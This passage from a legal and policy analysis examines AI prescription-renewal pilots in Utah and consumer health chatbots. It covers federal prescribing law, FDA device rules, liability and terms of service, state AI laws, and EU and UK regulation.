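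As the software improves, there will probably be less reason for a physician to check every routine renewal with complete records. There is more reason to check when the record has gaps the physician can fill. Even a reviewer who knew less medicine than the AI could protect the woman on lisinopril by refusing to renew her prescription without a recent potassium result.

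## Legal arguments over authority and liability

Whether a clinician must be present to refuse is also a legal question. Utah has promised not to enforce some of its rules against companies testing AI. Federal law on drugs and medical devices still applies to those companies, and patients can still sue them. Courts have so far said very little about how these laws apply to health agents.

### Who may prescribe

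State laws determine who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs, and they assume that a licensed person does it. Federal law, in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, also allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill the prescriber has authorised. A drug dispensed in any other way counts as misbranded, which can bring civil or criminal penalties.

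A renewal cannot be treated as a refill, because the original prescriber has not authorised any more of the drug. A practitioner has to write a new prescription.

In the New England Journal of Medicine, the law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh questioned whether Doctronic's system meets this requirement. *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, a post on the physician's blog Guts and Growth, quotes their view that federal law would override state law even if Utah allows AI to prescribe unsupervised. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, Gerke reads the statute as requiring a licensed human and says a state waiver does not automatically make the technology lawful under federal law.

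Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate (Bressman, 2026, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*). The wording of the statute gives this reply some support. Congress left it to the states to decide who is "licensed by law", which is why nurse practitioners can prescribe once a state lets them. A state could arguably let software prescribe on the same basis.

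But Utah has not licensed Doctronic's software. It has only agreed, through a waiver, not to punish the company for operating without a licence. In his Public Citizen column *Outrage of the Month*, Steinbrook (2026) treats the waiver as the reason the drugs are not misbranded, though he adds that courts or Congress may have to decide whether a "practitioner" can be nonhuman. Gerke's reading seems stronger on this point.

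Doctronic might have a stronger legal argument if it relied on its doctors' authority. The Utah agreement provides for a clinician to be the named prescriber, even if that clinician has no direct contact with the patient. In ordinary clinics, staff approve many renewals under a written protocol, and Doctronic could argue that its software does the same on a physician's behalf. The comparison weakens in the later phases, when the named prescriber may never see a decision and a language model rather than a checklist has gathered the facts behind it.

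For now, the dispute is mostly about those later phases. As far as the public record shows, a licensed physician still approves every Doctronic renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Nolla Health could raise the federal question sooner, because after the first 100 patients its software may send prescriptions directly.

Private people cannot sue to enforce the federal drug statute, so a patient or a medical society could not use it to stop the pilots. Gerke told Technology Networks that "it all comes down to the FDA", which enforces the statute. Misbranding occurs when someone dispenses the drug, which exposes the pharmacy to liability as well as Doctronic. A large pharmacy chain could therefore hold up a pilot by refusing AI-issued prescriptions, even without a court ruling.

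#### A bill to make AI a practitioner

The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would remove much of this doubt by including AI in the definition of a practitioner. The AI would qualify only if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology.

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

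Doctronic would probably not qualify even if the bill became law, because it has no known FDA authorisation and Utah allowed it to operate through a contract. A lawyer could argue that the contract is enough, since a state statute allows such contracts, but that would not settle the question of FDA authorisation.

The bill's existence also suggests that AI may not be able to prescribe legally today. Bressman concludes, more cautiously, that the law is unsettled until Congress acts. The bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" the law, which is consistent with either view.

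*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Schweikert, 2026) proposed a narrower version in June. It would treat AI as a licensed provider when it prescribes at military hospitals or under TRICARE, the health programme for service members and their families. It would again require FDA authorisation. The amendment would change military law but not the pharmacy rule, so it might not fully settle the question even for service members.

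#### Prescriptions that cross a state line

The law firm Quarles' newsletter *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* warns that an AI renewal from Utah may not be valid if the patient tries to fill it in another state, and that the pharmacist there may not be able to tell that AI issued it. Unlike Utah, some states are restricting AI. Since January 2026, Oregon has forbidden any "nonhuman entity" to use a nursing title.

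A presidential order from December 2025 adds to the uncertainty by directing federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that stand in the way of a uniform national policy. The law firm Quarles says Utah's pilot appears to conflict with the order. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the pilot may also fit the order's aim of promoting innovation. The second reading is more plausible because Utah is lifting restrictions on AI. States that restrict medical AI have more reason to worry about the order.

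### Whether the agent is a medical device

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the software has to meet four criteria:

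- It does not process medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA published new guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026, the day Utah announced the Doctronic pilot. The main change, which helps tools for doctors, is that the FDA will no longer enforce device rules merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

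The exemption does not clearly cover software that talks to patients. If an agent tells the woman on lisinopril that a potassium of 5.8 is nothing to worry about, no professional receives the recommendation or can check its basis, so the software fails the last two criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The CITI Program, which offers training in research rules, calls such software "generally device territory".

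A health chatbot that only provides general education usually falls outside the definition of a device. The FDA has also long chosen not to enforce its rules against many low-risk apps, such as those that help patients track a condition without suggesting a specific treatment.

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so the exemption can cover some of an agent's functions and not others. When Amazon's agent sends a renewal request to a One Medical clinician, that function might qualify if the clinician can see the reasons for any recommendation. The same agent's explanation of a lab result to the patient would not qualify.

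During the phase in which a physician approves each renewal, Doctronic can argue that its software supports a professional. It can no longer make that argument once the software sends prescriptions to the pharmacy by itself.

Makers of consumer assistants can also cite their products' stated purpose in their defence. OpenAI and Microsoft tell users that their health products are not for diagnosis or treatment. Despite such a disclaimer, the FDA can consider a company's advertising and other evidence of what it intends. OpenAI has publicised how reliably its models recommend emergency care, which makes its disclaimer a little less convincing.

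#### What the FDA has done so far

In January 2026, the FDA declined to comment on Doctronic and said the issue was outside its regulatory purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That position is hard to reconcile with the agency's guidance. Gerke, Cohen and Parikh wrote that Doctronic's system "should probably be considered a device", and Bressman reached the same conclusion from the FDA's documents.

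By July, an FDA spokesperson had told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Perrone described the FDA's approach as hands-off and reported that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission. The FDA appears to have taken no public enforcement action since then against Doctronic or the large consumer assistants.

The FDA's silence does not make a product legal. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or could step in later if it decides that Doctronic needs authorisation. Zach Boyd of Utah's AI policy office said the state would handle its own part and leave the rest to the FDA, so the two regulators could each leave the question of authorisation to the other.

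In January, ARPA-H, a research funding agency in the same federal health department as the FDA, launched a programme called ADVOCATE to develop AI agents for patients with heart failure and other serious heart disease. The agents are meant to manage care around the clock, including adjusting medication, with a second AI system supervising them. ARPA-H wants the technology to obtain FDA authorisation. Changing a heart failure drug is riskier than renewing a statin, so the two could deserve different treatment. But Doctronic's formulary also includes heart failure drugs, and it is odd for ARPA-H to plan on FDA review while the FDA describes a similar activity as outside its remit.

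#### What device review would add

If the FDA treated Doctronic's software as a device that needs review, the company would typically have to show evidence of its safety and effectiveness before selling it. It would also have to return to the agency before making significant changes, unless the FDA had already approved a plan for them. This second requirement would address one of Michelle Mello's concerns. Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, quotes her warning that vendors may push through substantial updates with less scrutiny than the original system received.

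Bressman objects that device review suits software with one narrow task, such as reading a particular type of scan, where testers can measure performance on a fixed set of cases. A language model can explain a blood test, advise on a dose and discuss diet in the same conversation. Doctronic's renewals from a fixed list of drugs are narrower, so his objection applies more to ChatGPT or Amazon's agent than to Doctronic's.

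### Who answers for harm

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named, licensed clinician, whom a state board can discipline and whose insurer can pay. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi compared this with automated renewal in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of their argument, five parties could each bear some responsibility for an automated renewal: Doctronic, a physician under contract who checked only earlier requests, the pharmacy, the state office that allowed the pilot, and the patient, who agreed to Doctronic's terms.

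The table applies this list to the woman with high potassium, assuming that Doctronic's software renews her lisinopril and she is later injured.

| Party | Why it might be responsible | What it could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Its software renewed the drug without a recent potassium result | The result was not in its data, and the patient accepted its terms |
| The reviewing or named physician | They approved the renewal, or lent their name to it | In later phases, they never saw the case |
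| The pharmacy | It dispensed the tablets and could have asked questions | The prescription looked routine, and the pharmacist had no lab values |
| Utah | It allowed the pilot | The law usually protects a state from claims over such regulatory decisions |
| The patient | She did not mention the test | Nobody had told her the result |

The list omits the urgent care clinic that found a dangerous potassium level and did not call her, though the clinic perhaps has the most to explain. Failure to pass on an abnormal result is a familiar malpractice claim. When an agent errs because it lacks information, whoever had that information may share the blame.

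Dividing responsibility can reduce the compensation a patient receives. In Utah, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a court puts the woman's losses at $200,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to Doctronic, 40% to the clinic and 10% to her. Doctronic would owe $100,000 and the clinic $80,000. If a contract limited Doctronic's payment to $200, the clinic would not have to make up the difference.

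#### Doctronic's terms of service

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described a clause that caps damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would have to buy more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200.

The same section of the terms stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services create no doctor–patient relationship. A doctor's legal duty to a patient normally arises from that relationship, so denying it could defeat a malpractice claim at the first step. Another clause disclaimed liability for harm from delayed care or misinterpreting the platform's output.

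Jaiswal and colleagues report that the terms also require individual arbitration. The patient would take the dispute to an arbitrator instead of a court and could not join a group claim. Few people would go to that trouble for $200. Arbitration is also usually private, so other patients might never learn of a serious error, and courts would have fewer chances to settle the law.

These clauses do not automatically make a company immune from liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence, partly because patients who need care are in no position to bargain. A Utah court does not have to follow that decision, and a person renewing a statin online has more alternatives than someone entering hospital. Even if a court would not enforce the clauses, they can discourage patients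 who assume they are valid from suing.

Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's. This helps protect patients because a young company might not be able to pay a large claim itself. But liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company legally owes. If the terms succeeded in reducing that to $200, the policy would be worth little to the patient.

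The policy office objected to the terms because Doctronic's system was in practice exercising clinical judgement. For prescription renewals, it proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship, and no longer applying the damages cap. These proposals did not mention arbitration. The state's slides for the medical board later listed clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot, but at the end of August Jaiswal and colleagues still described the terms as including the denial, the cap and the arbitration clause. Patients should check the current terms before relying on any of these changes.

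The Utah agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. The state has promised only to refrain from certain actions of its own, so a patient can still sue a physician whom the licensing division has agreed not to discipline.

#### Proving what happened

Doctronic has to log its software's decisions, but the state does not require it to keep an ordinary medical record that patients can request. The woman might have to bring a claim before she could get evidence of whether the software asked about recent blood tests and what she answered.

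Public Citizen asked Utah to require accessible records of the information the software used, its recommendations and the clinician's response. Keeping these records would take little extra work because the software already produces most of that information. The records would also help Doctronic when a patient misremembers the conversation.

Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum), is more sympathetic to the pilot than Gerke or Jaiswal. She points out that doctors do much renewal work without pay and that many long-term prescriptions change little, so the idea deserves careful analysis rather than automatic rejection. But she also criticises the terms of service and the lack of plans for independent evaluation. Utah has since started an independent review, which partly answers the second criticism.

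Mello said in June that it was unclear whether the company behind an AI prescriber would be responsible in the way a doctor is. According to Stanford Law School, she said courts have not worked this out "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

#### Advice from consumer assistants

Amazon's prescription renewals raise fewer new legal questions, because a One Medical clinician authorises each one and is responsible for that decision as usual. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for advice that no clinician sees.

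A patient could argue that the chatbot is a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI after a teenager's suicide, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. Wrong medical advice could fit either description. A missing crisis banner looks like a design defect, but a reassuring sentence about chest pain looks more like expression.

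A court will also want to know whether the Florida man suing OpenAI over his blood clot would have gone to hospital sooner without ChatGPT. This will be hard to prove, because his conversation history may show what the chatbot advised but not what he would otherwise have done. His request to halt the health features is unusual, since a court would have to weigh his injury against the benefits to millions of other users.

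### Medical associations and the case for licensing AI

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, warned that prescription renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". Its chief executive, John Whyte, said using AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and clinicians. The American College of Physicians also wants continued physician oversight.

Michelle McOmber, chief executive of the Utah Medical Association, told MedPage Today that the pilot was "completely inappropriate". She was worried about drug interactions, privacy and liability. She argued that if a renewal carried the name of the doctor who first prescribed the drug, that doctor would be liable for a decision they had no part in. The Utah agreement suggests that the named prescriber will be someone working with Doctronic. The original doctor would also have a good defence if they had no part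 in the renewal, but lawyers might still sue them, for example for not arranging a blood test months earlier.

Pharmacists are less opposed. According to Awesome Capital, the National Community Pharmacists Association is taking a "wait and see" approach and sees promise in AI for pharmacies and patients. It asked Utah to study whether the pilot leads people to take too many drugs or leaves their care more fragmented.

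Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told the Associated Press that the opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. The evidence for this is mixed. Doctors often renew prescriptions without pay, so losing that work would cost them little. But Mello notes that they also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for paid visits. Those visits have medical value too. *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, a JAMA article (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), warns that fewer meetings with clinicians would mean fewer chances to notice other problems.

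Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a Cicero template. Licensing the software under state law would answer part of Gerke's objection, but it would not change the FDA's authority over devices.

Bressman also wants to license AI, but with much stricter conditions. He compares the present situation with American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed wide differences in the quality of medical schools and led to common standards. He proposes national tests of whether a model invents facts, agrees with users too readily or gives different answers to the same question. Passing a written medical exam would not be enough. Without common standards, a company could start in the most lenient state and use its licence there to persuade other states to approve its model.

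Licensing doctors works partly because a licence belongs to one person, who changes slowly. A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so a licence for AI would need to cover a particular version or require new tests after every important update.

### State laws on AI and patients

California has passed several laws that apply to health agents:

- Since 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to disclose it and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt.
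- Since January 2026, developers may not use titles or phrases that imply their AI holds a health care licence. A product advertised as an "AI doctor", as Doctronic's is, could break this rule.
- Also since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the advice did not cause the injury.

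The first law exempts human-reviewed messages from its AI notice requirement, which gives clinics a reason to keep human review. It covers health care providers but not general assistants such as ChatGPT, even though those are less likely to have a clinician reviewing their answers.

A New York Senate bill introduced in 2025 (S7263) would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that would count as unlicensed practice of medicine if a person gave it. Users could sue for damages, and telling them that they were talking to a machine would not by itself protect the owner. The bill would give patients a clear defendant, but it might also lead companies to block useful explanations, because it is unclear when explaining a potassium result becomes practising medicine.

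Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI in mental health care from conducting therapy and from making treatment recommendations that a licensed professional has not reviewed. Legion Health's renewals of psychiatric drugs in Utah are not therapy, but a similar rule for prescribing would end any pilot in which clinicians review only a sample of the AI's decisions. Texas and Wyoming take an approach closer to Utah's and waive some rules for companies testing AI.

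### How the EU and the UK would treat such an agent

European rules are more explicit about who may prescribe. Under EU law, a prescription is by definition issued by a qualified professional. UK medicines regulations list who may prescribe, including doctors and specially qualified nurses and pharmacists. A British version of Doctronic could prepare a renewal, but one of these professionals would have to issue it.

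The EU also regulates software for patients more clearly. Software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device in at least class IIa, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in such devices as high-risk and requires a design that lets people oversee it. A general assistant could still avoid these rules if its maker did not intend it for medical use. Britain still bases its device rules on older EU law, which puts much software in the lowest class and lets its makers assess it themselves.

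Patients in the EU and UK have better protection against terms like Doctronic's. The EU's new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and a court can presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. In the UK, a business cannot limit its liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence, so a $200 cap would not apply to such a claim.
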